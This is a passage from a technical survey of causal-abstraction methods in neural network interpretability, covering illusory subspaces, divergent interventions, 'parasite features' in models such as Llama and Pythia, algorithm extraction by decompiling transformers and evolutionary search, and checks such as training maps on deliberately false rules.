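But that figure depends on the vector's length. A swap along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, and the part that remains is shorter. Rescaling it to length 1 brings the output back to 5, although the reply states in a footnote that rescaling would make the result worse. The illusory direction also reaches 5 after rescaling, because the network's single output depends on only one direction. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as $h_3$ keeps. The copying network therefore can't show whether the test works.

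Both sides accept that this network has no uniquely correct description. Its output equals $x-x+x$, so either of two copies of $x$ can be described as the one that reaches the output, and a rotation of the hidden units exchanges the roles of $h_3$ and the illusory direction. Makelov and colleagues answer that a similar exchange in GPT-2 would have to mix the block's hidden units with the residual stream, which are separate components. They also find it implausible that every such block holds two copies of a variable that cancel each other's effects. The result with random weights makes their answer fairly convincing.

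The objection to the size of the effect is stronger. GPT-2 solves 91.6% of these sentences, so an IIA of 4.2% would normally count as a failure to find the variable. The measure of preference can also fall by half without changing the answer, as when the probability of the right name drops from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov and colleagues respond that several components contribute to the same signal, and that three contributions of this size would change the answer. This is a reasonable defence of their measure, but a search that maximised IIA would still have discarded the direction. The experiments with facts reached high success rates, but each direction was trained and tested on a single pair of facts, and the reply points out that the direction may only return the source's answer for that pair.

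### States that no input produces

Reaching a state that no input produces is not enough to show that a map is wrong. In the copying network, every input produces a state of the form $(x,0,x)$. The illusory swap leads to $(3,2,1)$, which does not have this form, but swapping the correct unit leads to $(1,0,5)$, which does not have it either.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, call such states divergent and prove that swaps almost always create some. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1,0) and the second from (0,1) gives (1,1), which lies outside the disc. Every swap produces a natural state only if the natural states fill a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes. Grant and colleagues also found divergence in practice with three common methods,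 including Boundless DAS on the price-range task in Alpaca.

They distinguish harmless from pernicious divergence. Divergence is harmless to a claim about what a layer computes if everything after the swap ignores it, or if later layers read only the sign of a variable and the swap gives it an unusual size but the right sign. Divergence is pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on the relevant natural inputs.

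Their example has a hidden state $(a,b,c,d)$ and three units that read it:

$$u_1=\max(0,\,0.75a+0.25b+0.5d-0.5),\quad u_2=\max(0,\,b-0.5),\quad u_3=\max(0,\,a+b-c-d)$$

The network assigns an input to class A if the sum of the units is positive and to class B otherwise. Each class has two natural states. The intervention adds the difference between the two class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each class B state.

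| State | $(u_1,u_2,u_3)$ | Class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural A: (1,0,1,0) | (0.25,0,0) | A |
| Natural A: (0,1,1,0) | (0,0.5,0) | A |
| Natural B: (0,0,1,0) | (0,0,0) | B |
| Natural B: (0,0,1,1) | (0,0,0) | B |
| Patched B: (0.5,0.5,1,−0.5) | (0,0,0.5) | A |
| Patched B: (0.5,0.5,1,0.5) | (0.25,0,0) | A |

Both patched states move to class A, as intended, but the state (0.5,0.5,1,−0.5) does so only through $u_3$, which is never active on natural inputs. The result is evidence that adding this vector makes the network answer "A", but it is poor evidence about how the network normally recognises class A.

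A hidden pathway can also have an effect that appears only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a class C, which both $u_3$ and a context signal support. After the patch, a context signal of 0.8 switches the answer to C, though it would be too weak to do so in any natural run. An experimenter who tested the patch only with weaker signals would miss this effect.

One suggested safeguard is to move a patched state back into the region between the natural states of the target class. For the state that relies on $u_3$, this gives (0.5,0.5,1,0), which the network assigns to class B, so the patch no longer appears to succeed. However, this point is the average of the two natural A states. Since the network doesn't classify even that average as A, a failure after this correction is weak evidence against a map.

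Another safeguard, from Grant and colleagues, is a penalty applied during the search. This counterfactual latent loss pulls each patched state towards the average of natural states with the variable values that the swap should produce. In Alpaca, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering the IIA. In a synthetic task with ten classes, training on a version of the penalty alone cut the measured divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, while the IIA stayed above 99%. The resulting maps also transferred better to classes not seen in the search. However, the penalty doesn't distinguish harmless from pernicious divergence, and Grant and colleagues warn that reducing divergence doesn't rule out hidden pathways.

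### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general failure. It can occur even when the network uses both directions the map joins, as long as it uses them for different purposes.

They start from the fact that a high-level variable has an input side, which determines its value, and an output side, which determines what the value does to the answer. For a variable with values 0 and 1, they define two kinds of direction:

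- A discriminative direction separates the inputs. States from inputs with value 1 all lie above a threshold $\delta_{\text{disc}}$ along it, and states from inputs with value 0 all lie below $-\delta_{\text{disc}}$.
- A steering direction controls the output. A state above $\delta_{\text{steer}}$ along it leads to the answer that the algorithm gives for value 1, and a state below $-\delta_{\text{steer}}$ leads to the answer for value 0.

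A parasite feature is a spurious variable that an alignment map creates by using a discriminative direction to move the state along a causally unrelated steering direction. Sutter and colleagues don't define "causally unrelated" exactly, but they suggest it is usually enough that the two concepts are unrelated in the data, or that moving along the discriminative direction doesn't affect the boundary that the steering direction controls.

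#### A case with two neurons

Suppose a language model has a number neuron, which is −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one, and later layers use its sign to choose between "is" and "are". The model also has a gender neuron, which is −1 for masculine and 1 for feminine, but the rest of the network doesn't use it. The proposed algorithm incorrectly describes the network as choosing "is" for masculine subjects and "are" for feminine ones.

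The state is a pair (gender, number). The base "the man" gives (−1,−1), and the source "the woman" gives (1,−1). Swapping in the source's value for the gender neuron alone has no effect on the verb. Swapping along the direction at 45 degrees to both neurons adds (1,1) to the base, which is the part of the difference (2,0) that lies along that direction. The result is (0,0), on the boundary between singular and plural.

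An invertible linear map can go further, because it need not write along the direction it reads. If $r$ is the direction it reads and $w$ the direction it writes, a swap gives

$$h'=h_b+\langle r,\,h_s-h_b\rangle\,w,\qquad \langle r,w\rangle=1$$

where $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the base and source states. Take $r=(1,0.5)$ and $w=(0.5,1)$. The map reads a difference of 2 and adds (1,2), which gives (0,1). The number neuron is now positive, so the model continues "the man" with "are", as the absurd algorithm predicts. Swapping in the other direction gives (0,−3) and the verb "is", which also matches.

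Same-gender pairs need separate treatment. If base and source are both "the woman", the algorithm predicts "are", but the model still outputs "is" after the swap. No alignment map could fix this, because patching an input with itself has no effect. In their version of this task, Sutter and colleagues train same-gender pairs towards no change in the odds of the two verb forms. The score therefore measures whether gender can steer the verb, not whether the network's output matches the algorithm's on every pair.

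#### The three assumptions and the theorem

Theorem 1 in *Parasite Features* states when an invertible linear map can match a network to such an algorithm. It assumes that a steering direction exists, that a discriminative direction exists, and that the states are well enough separated. For the last assumption, the two directions must not be parallel, and

$$\frac{g}{v}>\frac{m+\delta_{\text{steer}}}{2\,\delta_{\text{disc}}}$$

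Here $g$ is the smallest distance between a natural state and a steering threshold, and $m$ is the largest distance of any natural state from zero along the steering direction. $v$ is the largest difference along the discriminative direction between two states of the same class.

The proof constructs a map that reads along the discriminative direction and writes along a mixture of the discriminative and steering directions. Each unit of difference that it reads moves the state by $\kappa$ along the steering direction, where $\kappa$ can be chosen freely. States from opposite classes differ by more than $2\delta_{\text{disc}}$, so any $\kappa$ above the right-hand side of the inequality moves every base state across the threshold. States from the same class differ by at most $v$, so any $\kappa$ below the left-hand side does not move them across it. The assumption guarantees that some $\kappa$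 satisfies both bounds.

For example, suppose the gender neuron is slightly noisy, with a size between 0.9 and 1.1, while the number neuron is always −1 and the steering threshold is 0.5. The left side is then 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and the right side is 1.5/1.8 ≈ 0.83. With $\kappa=1$, swapping in a feminine source raises the number neuron from −1 to at least 0.8, while a swap within one gender moves it by at most 0.2.

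The theorem also requires the network to agree with the algorithm on ordinary runs, a premise its statement omits. For same-class pairs, the proof shows that the network keeps its original answer, but an abstraction requires the algorithm's answer, so the two must already match. This premise fails for feminine subjects in the agreement task, but it holds for an algorithm that solves its task, which is the kind researchers usually propose.

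Sutter and colleagues prove a similar theorem for rotations, under stricter conditions. A rotation can't amplify what it reads, so the discriminative direction has to separate the classes by a wide margin: $\delta_{\text{disc}}$ must exceed $m+\delta_{\text{steer}}$. There is also a limit on how much states of the same class may vary. In the two-neuron case, the margin is too small, which is why the rotation only reached the boundary. If the gender neuron took the values −3 and 3 instead, the swap at 45 degrees would give (0,2) and the verb "are". (The published proof swaps along the difference of the two directions, which pushes the output the wrong way. Using their sum fixes this.)

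The subspace illusion is a special case in which the map combines a discriminative direction that the network does not use with a steering direction that is normally inactive. Parasite features require neither kind of direction. A real language model may use gender to choose between "he" and "she" and number to choose between "is" and "are", and a map can still combine the two features in a single direction. Removing the part of that direction that the network does not use may then have little effect, and the patched state may be close to states that plural subjects naturally produce.

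### Two experiments with language models

Sutter and colleagues used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations to search for parasite features. Each map rotates the whole layer, then applies an invertible linear map to the first two coordinates and swaps one of them.

They trained such maps on Pythia-1b to make the subject's gender control the number of the verb, using 400 pairs of sentences for training and 50 for testing. The maps had a strong effect in many layers, while rotations had a weaker and less consistent effect. They measured the effect as the change in the log-odds of the predicted verb form, where a change of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. This change can be large even if the more likely verb form stays the same, so these results are not comparable to a high IIA.

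Results for two other models show that rotations are not safe either. In Qwen2-1.5b, the best score was 2.83 for the flexible maps and 2.03 for rotations. In GPT-2 Medium, rotations did slightly better, with 2.53 against 2.46 for the flexible maps.

The other experiment is more worrying because it used a plausible variable, whereas nobody would seriously propose that gender controls verb number. The variable was the carry in two-digit addition, taken from the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues. Llama-3.1-8B solves over 99% of these sums, but Mueller and colleagues could not locate the carry with rotations. The more flexible maps succeeded, reliably producing the expected changes in the answer on 1,000 test items. For example, swapping the carry from "18 + 11" into "27 + 64" should change the answer from 91 to 81.

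Sutter and colleagues then kept the same inputs and trained maps for false rules, in which the carry is worth a number from 1 to 9 instead of 10. If the carry were worth 3, for example, the swap above should give 88. For each of these numbers, a map made the network follow the false rule in at least 96.6% of cases. The high score for the true rule is therefore almost no evidence that this layer uses the carry.

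A mapping that misdescribes the network can pass the test even when the test set contains new words. In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues made the topic of a review (food or entertainment) control whether Llama judged the review positive or negative. When they tested nouns and adjectives that weren't used in the search, a swap still made the target judgement 37 times more likely relative to the other.

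### How to check for a parasite

The two-neuron case suggests a simple check. The map there reads the coordinate $z_1=\text{gender}+0.5\times\text{number}$, and one can take $z_2=\text{gender}-0.5\times\text{number}$ as the other coordinate. Swapping them from "the woman" into "the man" gives:

| Coordinates swapped | (gender, number) | Verb |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | (−1,−1) | is |
| $z_1$ | (0,1) | are |
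| $z_2$ | (0,−3) | is |
| Both | (1,−1) | is |

Swapping $z_1$ raises the number neuron by 2, while swapping $z_2$ lowers it by 2. In natural inputs the two always change together, so their effects cancel and swapping both leaves the verb unchanged. If the plane held a variable that controlled the verb, swapping both would change it. Swapping the whole feed-forward block in GPT-2 tested the same thing and also failed to produce the expected effect. A faithfulness test on $z_2$ would also reject the candidate mapping. If the base is "the woman" and the source is "the man", swapping $z_2$ alone gives (0,1) and changes the verb, although the candidate treats $z_2$ as irrelevant.

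#### Sweeping the plane

Sutter and colleagues ran a fuller version of this check. They moved the states of test inputs to points across the two-dimensional plane the map found, let the network finish each run, and plotted how its output changed. For both the carry and the gender variable, the two classes of input were clearly separated along one diagonal, but the output changed only along the other, and both classes lay in a region where it was constant. Moving a state from where carrying sums lie to where other sums lie therefore didn't change the answer.

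For comparison, the paper plotted a genuine feature in Pythia-1b, whether the subject is singular or plural. Singular subjects already lay in the region that produced singular verbs, and plural subjects in the region that produced plural verbs. This is the paper's clearest evidence that the sweep can separate the two cases, but one genuine feature doesn't show how often the sweep would wrongly reject others.

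The position of the natural inputs is also better evidence than the angle between the diagonals, because an invertible linear map can change angles but can't move an input from one output region to another. The sweep is easy to read only in two dimensions. A larger subspace would require choosing a slice of it or relying on swapping the whole subspace.

#### Removing the subspace

If a network relies on a variable in some subspace, removing that subspace should harm its performance. When Sutter and colleagues removed the plane they had found for the carry, accuracy on two-digit addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random planes at the same layer gave an average accuracy of 99.12%, with a spread of 0.13 points over ten trials.

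The drop is somewhat larger than for the random planes, but it is tiny given that 45 of the 100 possible pairs of final digits produce a carry. If the network stored the carry only in this plane, removing the plane should cause errors in far more than one sum in 300.

However, networks can compensate for missing components. A later layer may contain a copy of the carry or recompute it from the digits, so the network could normally use this plane and still perform well without it. Redundant copies could also make a genuine variable look inactive in the sweep. Random planes don't solve this problem, because they show how much damage an arbitrary removal does, but not how much to expect from removing a genuine variable. Removing a known genuine feature from the same network would help.

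The check also requires a task that the network can do. It couldn't be run for the gender variable, because the model never makes verbs agree with gender.

#### Training on a rule that is known to be false

The experiment with false values for the carry seems the most useful check for an automated search, because it needs no plots and no assumptions about how the network compensates. The search keeps the same network, inputs and class of maps, but gives the variable an effect that the network certainly doesn't compute. If the false rule scores nearly as well as the true one, the score isn't evidence for the true one. The true rule could still be right, because Llama might represent the carry elsewhere or non-linearly, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge.

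The counterfactual latent loss might also help during training. When the search patches the gender of "the woman" into "the man", the penalty would pull the patched state towards natural states with singular feminine subjects, which produce "is". Finding a parasite requires the output "are", so the two objectives would conflict. Nobody seems to have tested this on parasite features.

### An idle variable that passes as a cause

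A match can be misleading even without a recoding. Suppose a network has two binary inputs, the number and the gender of a subject. An interior variable $A$ copies the number, another variable $B$ copies the gender, and the output copies $A$. Nothing uses $B$, so gender has no effect on the output. In the test set, every masculine subject happens to be singular and every feminine subject plural.

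In one candidate algorithm, gender determines $M$, and $M$ determines the verb. The mapping matches $M$ with $A$. On ordinary runs, the algorithm and the network agree because gender and number always have the same value. They also agree under interventions on internal variables. For a masculine singular subject, setting $A$ to "plural" makes the network produce a plural verb, and setting $M$ to that value does the same in the algorithm. The candidate passes every such test, although it wrongly treats gender as the cause.

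Restricting the algorithm to cases where gender and number coincide makes its predictions correct, but the explanation still gets the cause wrong. Changing only the gender input exposes the error, because the algorithm's verb changes and the network's does not. A faithfulness test that changes the number input, which the algorithm leaves unmapped, also exposes it. So does a single natural sentence with a plural masculine subject, where the network outputs "are" and the algorithm predicts "is".

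## Searching over high-level models: symbolic, evolutionary and unsupervised methods

The searches described so far start from an algorithm that a person wrote. Often nobody knows which algorithm a network runs, so the search has to propose an algorithm as well as locate it in the network. Researchers in program synthesis, physics and cognitive science have built many searches for unknown models. Most score a proposed model by how well it reproduces outputs or recorded values, and few intervene on the system to check that it works as the model describes.

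### Automata and programs from recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries everything it remembers in a hidden state. A finite automaton does the same with a small set of discrete states and a table that gives the next state for each symbol. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017) searches the space of automata by treating the network as a teacher, an approach that goes back to an algorithm by Dana Angluin from 1987:

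1. Ask the network whether it accepts various strings, and group the prefixes that no continuation has yet told apart.
2. Build an automaton with one state for each group.
3. Look for a string on which the automaton and the network disagree. If there is one, use it to split a group, and repeat.

The last step is hard because there are infinitely many strings. The method therefore divides the network's hidden states into a few regions, which gives a second, rougher automaton, and compares it with the proposed one. When the two disagree on a string, the network's output shows which is wrong. If the proposed automaton is wrong, the string is a counterexample. If the second one is wrong, the regions are too coarse and the method splits one of them.

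The method scores an automaton by its agreement with the network on strings and makes no interventions. Swapping whole hidden states would add nothing to this test. Suppose an experimenter replaces the network's hidden state partway through a base string with the state it reaches after some source prefix. The network then behaves exactly as if it had read the source prefix, so its final answer is the one it ordinarily gives to the source prefix followed by the rest of the base string. An automaton that agrees with the network on all strings therefore also predicts the result of every such swap.

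An extracted automaton can be a valid but shallow abstraction, because it doesn't show how the network encodes each state. For example, a network that counts ones modulo 4 might store the count as four unrelated codes or as two separate binary digits. Both versions give the same four-state automaton, and only swapping part of the hidden state could distinguish them.

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) introduces MIPS, a system that uses an autoencoder to assign integer codes to a recurrent network's hidden states, which turns the network into a finite state machine. MIPS then searches for Boolean or integer formulas that reproduce the machine's transitions and writes the result as Python code. It solved 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 did not solve. GPT-4 solved 30.

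The choice of codes affects which program MIPS can find. If the counting network's states get the codes 0 to 3, the natural formula for reading a symbol $x$ is $s'=(s+x)\bmod 4$. If each state gets two binary digits, the same table becomes

$$b_0'=b_0\oplus x,\qquad b_1'=b_1\oplus(b_0\wedge x)$$

where $\oplus$ is exclusive or. Both programs solve the task. The formula describes the network's mechanism only if the digits correspond to parts of the hidden state that one can change separately, and solving the task doesn't test that.

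### Decompiling transformers

Transformers keep information about every position in the input, so a single table of states suits them poorly. RASP is a programming language whose operations mirror a transformer's parts. The Tracr compiler turns RASP programs into transformer weights. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) work in the opposite direction, from transformers trained in the usual way to RASP programs.

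Their dialect has four main operations. One scores how relevant each earlier position is to the current one, and another uses those scores to average a variable over positions, as an attention head does. Elementwise operations change the value at each position separately, and a projection converts a variable into scores for the next token.

The search starts by rewriting the whole network as a program. Huang and colleagues prove that this rewriting is exact if every layer normalisation (a rescaling whose size depends on the input) behaves like a fixed linear step. Each variable in the program follows one path through the network, such as "the tokens that head 2 of layer 1 gathered". Most variables have one entry per token type or position, so people can read them directly.

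The resulting program is far too long to be useful. With four attention heads, the number of variables grows about fivefold per layer, and each head needs a selector for every pair of variables. A one-layer model for finding the most frequent character in a string produced 56 lines, and a four-layer model for the same task produced 16,201,616 lines.

The remaining steps delete or simplify parts of the program. Trainable gates replace inputs to operations with constants, and are trained on an objective that combines the change in the network's output with a penalty for program length. The method then tries to replace the remaining learned functions and matrices with simple ones from a library, such as "select the position whose token equals this one". Huang and colleagues vary the penalty and keep the shortest program that matches the network's predictions at every relevant position on at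 least 90% of inputs. Both programs for finding the most frequent character shrank to the same three lines, which count how often each character occurs and use the counts as scores for the answer.

The models were trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested on inputs of 51 to 150 tokens. For 8 of the 11 algorithmic tasks, a model generalized to the longer inputs. The method decompiled the models for those 8 tasks and failed on the other 3. For 14 of the 17 formal languages, a model generalized to the longer inputs. The method succeeded on 9 of those 14 languages and on none of the other 3.

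Some of the programs contain details that nobody would guess from the outputs. One network had learned to continue strings of nested brackets up to four deep, with "a" as the opening bracket and "b" as the closing one. A programmer would probably keep a depth counter. The network instead averages over all the tokens so far, which gives it only the proportions of each symbol. It allows another "a" if

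$$\#a-\#b<4\cdot\#\mathrm{BOS}$$

where BOS is the marker at the start of the string. The marker occurs exactly once, so its share of the average gives the network a unit for measuring depth. After "aab", for example, the depth is 1, and the network allows either bracket but not the end of the string.

#### What the interventions check

Huang and colleagues use interventions, since the pruning overwrites parts of the computation and keeps whatever turns out to matter. They also don't search separately for an abstraction map. The network's weights determine what each variable contains and how later steps use it, so there is much less room for a contrived translation than with a trained map.

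But the final test compares only outputs. In the bracket program, doubling the share of BOS inside the network should raise the depth limit from four to eight. Making a swap or edit of this kind would test the mechanism much more directly than checking agreement on ordinary strings. Such a test would matter most for the library functions, because the method accepts them on output agreement alone.

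The translation also recovers the network's activations from the program's variables, whereas an abstraction map must recover the variables from the activations. Recovering the variables may be impossible when many of them share a narrow layer. Some of the models have only 16 dimensions, while a position variable needs at least 150 entries, one for each position. An experimenter could still intervene on a variable by changing its contribution along one path, but the variables need not occupy separate groups of coordinates.

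Pruning finds a sufficient program, which may not capture everything the network does. If a network has two mechanisms that can each solve the task, the length penalty favours keeping only one. Huang and colleagues report that different penalties and training seeds can yield different programs, though these are often similar. For copying strings in which no pair of neighbouring tokens repeats, they found two quite different programs.

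Failures are hard to interpret. Huang and colleagues plausibly suggest that models which fail on longer inputs have no short program to find. However, the method also failed on nested brackets with a maximum depth of three, because that model's layer normalisation could not be made linear, although the method succeeded at depths of two, four and twelve. Huang and colleagues also kept the model that generalised best for each task, and every model was small and trained on a single task. They think a whole language model is unlikely to have a short program but may contain short programs for particular tasks.

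### Evolutionary search for formulas and programs

Evolutionary search works without a starting program. It keeps a population of candidates, changes or combines them at random, and gives the better ones more offspring. *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer et al., 2020) applied this method to the internal messages of graph networks trained to predict how particles move. These networks compute a message for every pair of particles and add up the messages each particle receives. A penalty kept the messages compact, and they turned out to be linear combinations of the physical force's components. A genetic search then looked for formulas that reproduced the recorded messages, trading error against length, and rediscovered known force laws. On a dark matter simulation, it found a new formula that generalised better than the original network.

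As with a probe, a good fit to recorded values usually doesn't show that the network uses them. Here the architecture provides most of the missing evidence, because particles can affect each other only through messages, a bottleneck that transformers lack.

More recent systems use a language model to write the variations. This approach comes from FunSearch, which repeatedly generates modified programs and scores them with an external objective, as described in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026). In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (2025), Pablo Samuel Castro and colleagues used FunSearch to evolve short programs that model how people, rats and fruit flies make choices in learning tasks, with fitness measured by how well each program predicted those choices. A program can predict choices well and still describe the wrong mechanism,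 and it is hard to check the mechanism in animals by intervening on a variable.

*AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gave each separately evolving population to a language-model agent that runs experiments between evaluations. On twelve problems with a known equation, this recovered the correct structure more often than the same system without experiments, and more often than existing genetic and language-model methods. The result is encouraging for the quality of the proposals, but the experiments examine the candidate program, not the system that generated the data, so they don't replace interventions on a network.

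*Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* evolves a program that condenses an agent's history into a small state. The search rewards states that are simple and let a fixed agent keep its success rate. Keeping the success rate shows that the state is enough for the task, but the agent may normally rely on other information in its history.

All of these systems measure a candidate's fitness by its behaviour or, at best, by how well it matches recorded activations. Anyone with a network's weights can do better, because each evaluation could include interventions inside the network.

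### Reading factors off a causal graph

*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* derives high-level variables from the pattern of which neurons affect which others. Its method, UCAD, doesn't require a proposed algorithm or names for the variables. It assumes that the neurons influence one another through a small number of hidden factors. Each factor summarises the neurons that feed it and passes on only that summary.

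Suppose the neurons $a$, $b$ and $c$ in one layer affect $d$, $e$ and $f$ in the next as follows:

| | $d$ | $e$ | $f$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $a$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $b$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $c$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Two factors explain this table. $Z_1$ depends on $a$ and $b$ and affects $d$ and $e$, while $Z_2$ depends on $b$ and $c$ and affects $e$ and $f$. In matrix form, the table is $A=Q\diamond R^{\top}$. $Q$ records which neurons feed which factors, $R$ records which factors affect which neurons, and $\diamond$ is matrix multiplication with "or" in place of addition. The minimum number of factors needed is the Boolean rank of $A$.

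UCAD's main theorem states that if the neurons follow such a structure, the model over the factors is a causal abstraction of the model over the neurons. The proof represents fixing a neuron as changing the rule for every factor that takes that neuron as input. The result satisfies Beckers and Halpern's requirement that the two models match for every distribution over inputs.

#### When the factors are unique

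Another theorem gives conditions under which only one set of factors fits the table. Each factor needs an anchor on both sides, one neuron that feeds only that factor and another affected only by that factor. In the example, $a$ and $d$ are anchors for $Z_1$, and $c$ and $f$ are anchors for $Z_2$. The row for $b$ combines the rows for $a$ and $c$, so $b$ needs no factor of its own.

Recovering the table from data requires more assumptions. At least two neurons must feed each factor, no unmeasured variable may influence several neurons at once, and the statistical dependencies in the data must match the graph. Even then, the values of a factor are determined only up to an invertible recoding. If each factor is a linear function of the neurons that feed it, only its scale and offset remain undetermined. The user also has to know the number of factors.

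Requiring anchors is less strict than requiring separate groups of neurons, since $b$ can feed both factors. The drawback is that fixing $a$ and $b$ to set $Z_1$ also changes the rule for $Z_2$, which depends on $b$.

Trained networks don't fit these assumptions well. In a fully connected layer, every neuron affects every neuron in the next, so the table contains only ones and a single factor explains it. If the rules into and out of that factor were complicated enough, one number could encode the state of the whole layer, like the serial number in the proof by Sutter and colleagues. UCAD avoids this in practice by penalising the number of connections and using linear functions or small networks for the rules. Its result therefore depends on which weak connections the penalty removes.

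#### Results on simulations and a small network

The training objective is the likelihood of each neuron's value given the factors that affect it, on ordinary runs and on runs where the experimenter fixes some neurons. In simulations with 16 to 128 variables and 3 to 8 true factors, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones, as long as at least one side of the mechanism was linear. Randomly mixed factors typically still scored 0.6 to 0.7, so this measure has a narrow useful range. In one setting with 64 variables, UCAD scored 0.93 and the mixed factors scored 0.69 or less. In the least favourable setting listed, UCAD scored 0.73 and the mixed factors 0.68.

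The test on real networks used five small ones trained to decide whether a number below one million is divisible by 6. Each had 96 hidden neurons. The data included 48,000 runs with one neuron fixed at a value from another input, along with 200,000 ordinary runs. This table gives the strongest dependence between any learned factor and each concept, on a scale from 0 to 1 that also captures non-linear relationships:

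| Concept | Dependence |
| --- | --- |
| Divisible by 2 | 0.88 |
| Divisible by 6 | 0.55 |
| Divisible by 3 | 0.32 |
| Sum of the digits | 0.16 |
| Divisible by 5 | 0.14 |
| Divisible by 7 | 0.07 |
| Divisible by 11 | 0.03 |

The evidence for divisibility by 2 is strong, but the evidence for the other concepts is weaker because the concepts are correlated. Half of all numbers are even and a sixth are divisible by 6, so a factor that tracked only evenness would score about 0.45 on divisibility by 6. A factor that held only the network's final answer would score about 0.63 on divisibility by 3, twice the observed figure. The results therefore don't show that the networks test separately for divisibility by 3.

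UCAD trains on neuron interventions but checks its factors only by correlation. Nobody has yet set one of these factors to a new value and compared the network's answer with a prediction. The paper names such steering experiments as the next step.

### Learning one map for many interventions

Another group of methods starts with data from both levels and learns the abstraction map between them. In 2023, Zennaro and colleagues introduced a version that trains all parts of the map together and measures fit by the worst error over several interventions. Training a separate map for each intervention is easier, but the maps may contradict each other. For example, a variable $M$ could get one readout when the experiment changes its cause and another when it changes $M$ itself. Requiring the same readout in both experiments removes one way to fit a wrong model.

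*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* reviews the successors. Felekis and colleagues (2024), Massidda and colleagues (2024) and D'Acunto and colleagues (2025) also need data or distributions from both levels, so their methods can help fit a proposed high-level model but can't produce one. Zhu and colleagues (2024) learn the high-level model, assuming that both models and both maps are linear and that every neuron belongs to a single variable. Kekić and colleagues (2024) learn a reduced model around one target variable that the user chooses.

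All of these methods have to decide which low-level states to merge. *Learning Invariances for Causal Abstraction Inference* (Kroeger, Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) uses a condition that allows states to be merged only if they have the same effect on every later variable. Total cholesterol violates this condition because it merges different combinations of LDL and HDL, which affect heart disease differently. Without further knowledge of the system, the only mapping guaranteed to satisfy the condition keeps every state separate and so does not simplify the system.

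Their solution is to use known invariances. If the order of three districts' votes doesn't affect an election, the eight possible results can be merged into four, one for each number of votes a candidate can get. But the invariance has to be real, so a picture can be merged with a rotated copy if the label is "cat" or "dog", but not if the label records whether the animal is lying on its side.

Kroeger and colleagues assume that the true causal model is unavailable. For a neural network it is available, so a search could test a proposed merger of two states by substituting one for the other and running the later layers. This test needs no assumption about invariances, but it covers only the states tested.

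### A design for evolutionary search with interventions

The design below is a construction from parts that exist separately, since no published system seems to combine an evolving population of high-level models with a score based on interventions. It has an outer search over models and an inner search that looks for each model's variables in the network:

1. Represent each high-level model as a small graph. The inputs and the output are fixed, and each interior variable has a rule built from a short list of operations.
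2. Create new models by changing an operation, rewiring an input, adding or deleting a variable, merging two variables, or exchanging parts of two models. A language model could also propose rewrites.
3. Discard models that disagree with the network on too many ordinary inputs. This takes almost no computation.
4. For each remaining model, train rotations to locate its variables, with the same layers, dimensions, training steps and number of random starts for all models.
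5. Score the model on base and source inputs that the inner search did not use, subtract a penalty for size, and select the parents of the next generation.

A possible fitness function is

$$\mathrm{fit}(H)=\min_{V,\,c}\,\mathrm{IIA}_{V,c}(H,\hat\tau_H)-\lambda\,|H|$$

Here $\hat\tau_H$ is the map found for model $H$, $V$ is an interior variable, $|H|$ is the number of operations in $H$, and $\lambda$ is the penalty per operation. The index $c$ denotes a type of base and source pair.

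#### Idle variables and useless maps

Taking the minimum over variables stops a model from hiding a bad variable behind several good ones. The minimum over kinds of pairs deals with maps that score 50% without finding anything. For a task with yes-or-no answers that the network solves, there are four kinds of pair:

| Answer that the model predicts after the swap | Swap has no effect | Swap copies the whole layer | Swap always reverses the answer |
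| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same as for base and source | right | right | wrong |
| Same as for base only | right | wrong | wrong |
| Same as for source only | wrong | right | right |
| Different from both | wrong | wrong | right |

In a balanced sample, each of these useless maps averages 50%, but its minimum is 0 because it fails completely on two kinds of pair.

An idle variable never changes the predicted answer, so two kinds of pair can't occur for it. Counting a missing kind as 0 removes idle variables from the population. The same rule rejects an interior variable that only copies the final answer. Some legitimate variables also lack certain kinds of pair, especially in tasks with many possible answers, so the researcher should decide before the search which kinds to require.

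#### Exceptions and the size penalty

Mutation will eventually produce models whose rules include exceptions that copy the network's mistakes. The penalty determines when such an exception improves a model's score. If $\lambda$ is 0.01 and an exception takes four operations, it has to raise the lowest accuracy by more than 4 points. An exception for one misjudged pair among the nine in the three-shape task would do this, but an exception for one pair in a million would not. A single operation that looks up an arbitrary table could hold any number of exceptions and be penalized as only one operation, so each table entry should count as an operation.

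#### An inner search that rescues bad models

The inner search is the riskiest part. If it could use any invertible map, then by the theorem of Sutter and colleagues, nearly every model that solves the task would have a map with perfect accuracy. Only the size penalty would distinguish these models, so the search would return the shortest program that solves the task, regardless of the network's internals.

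Milder versions of this can happen with restricted maps, as with the false rules for the carry in Llama. An evolutionary search using that class of map would have ranked ten models of similar size near the top, the true rule and nine false ones, and which one came first would have been largely due to chance.

An evolutionary search should keep the map class fixed. If a mutation could enlarge a subspace or add a layer to the map, selection would favour bigger maps because they fit more models. Unequal training can also bias selection. Starting each new model from its parent's map saves computation, but a model with many generations of ancestors then benefits from far more training than one with none. Retraining the leading models' maps from scratch with equal budgets would show how much of their advantage came from the extra training.

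The earlier check against a rule known to be false also works here. The researcher pairs each leading model with a false model of the same size and runs the same inner search on both. The check is worth running during the search over models as well as at the end, because a population that has adapted to a permissive inner search may no longer contain the right model.

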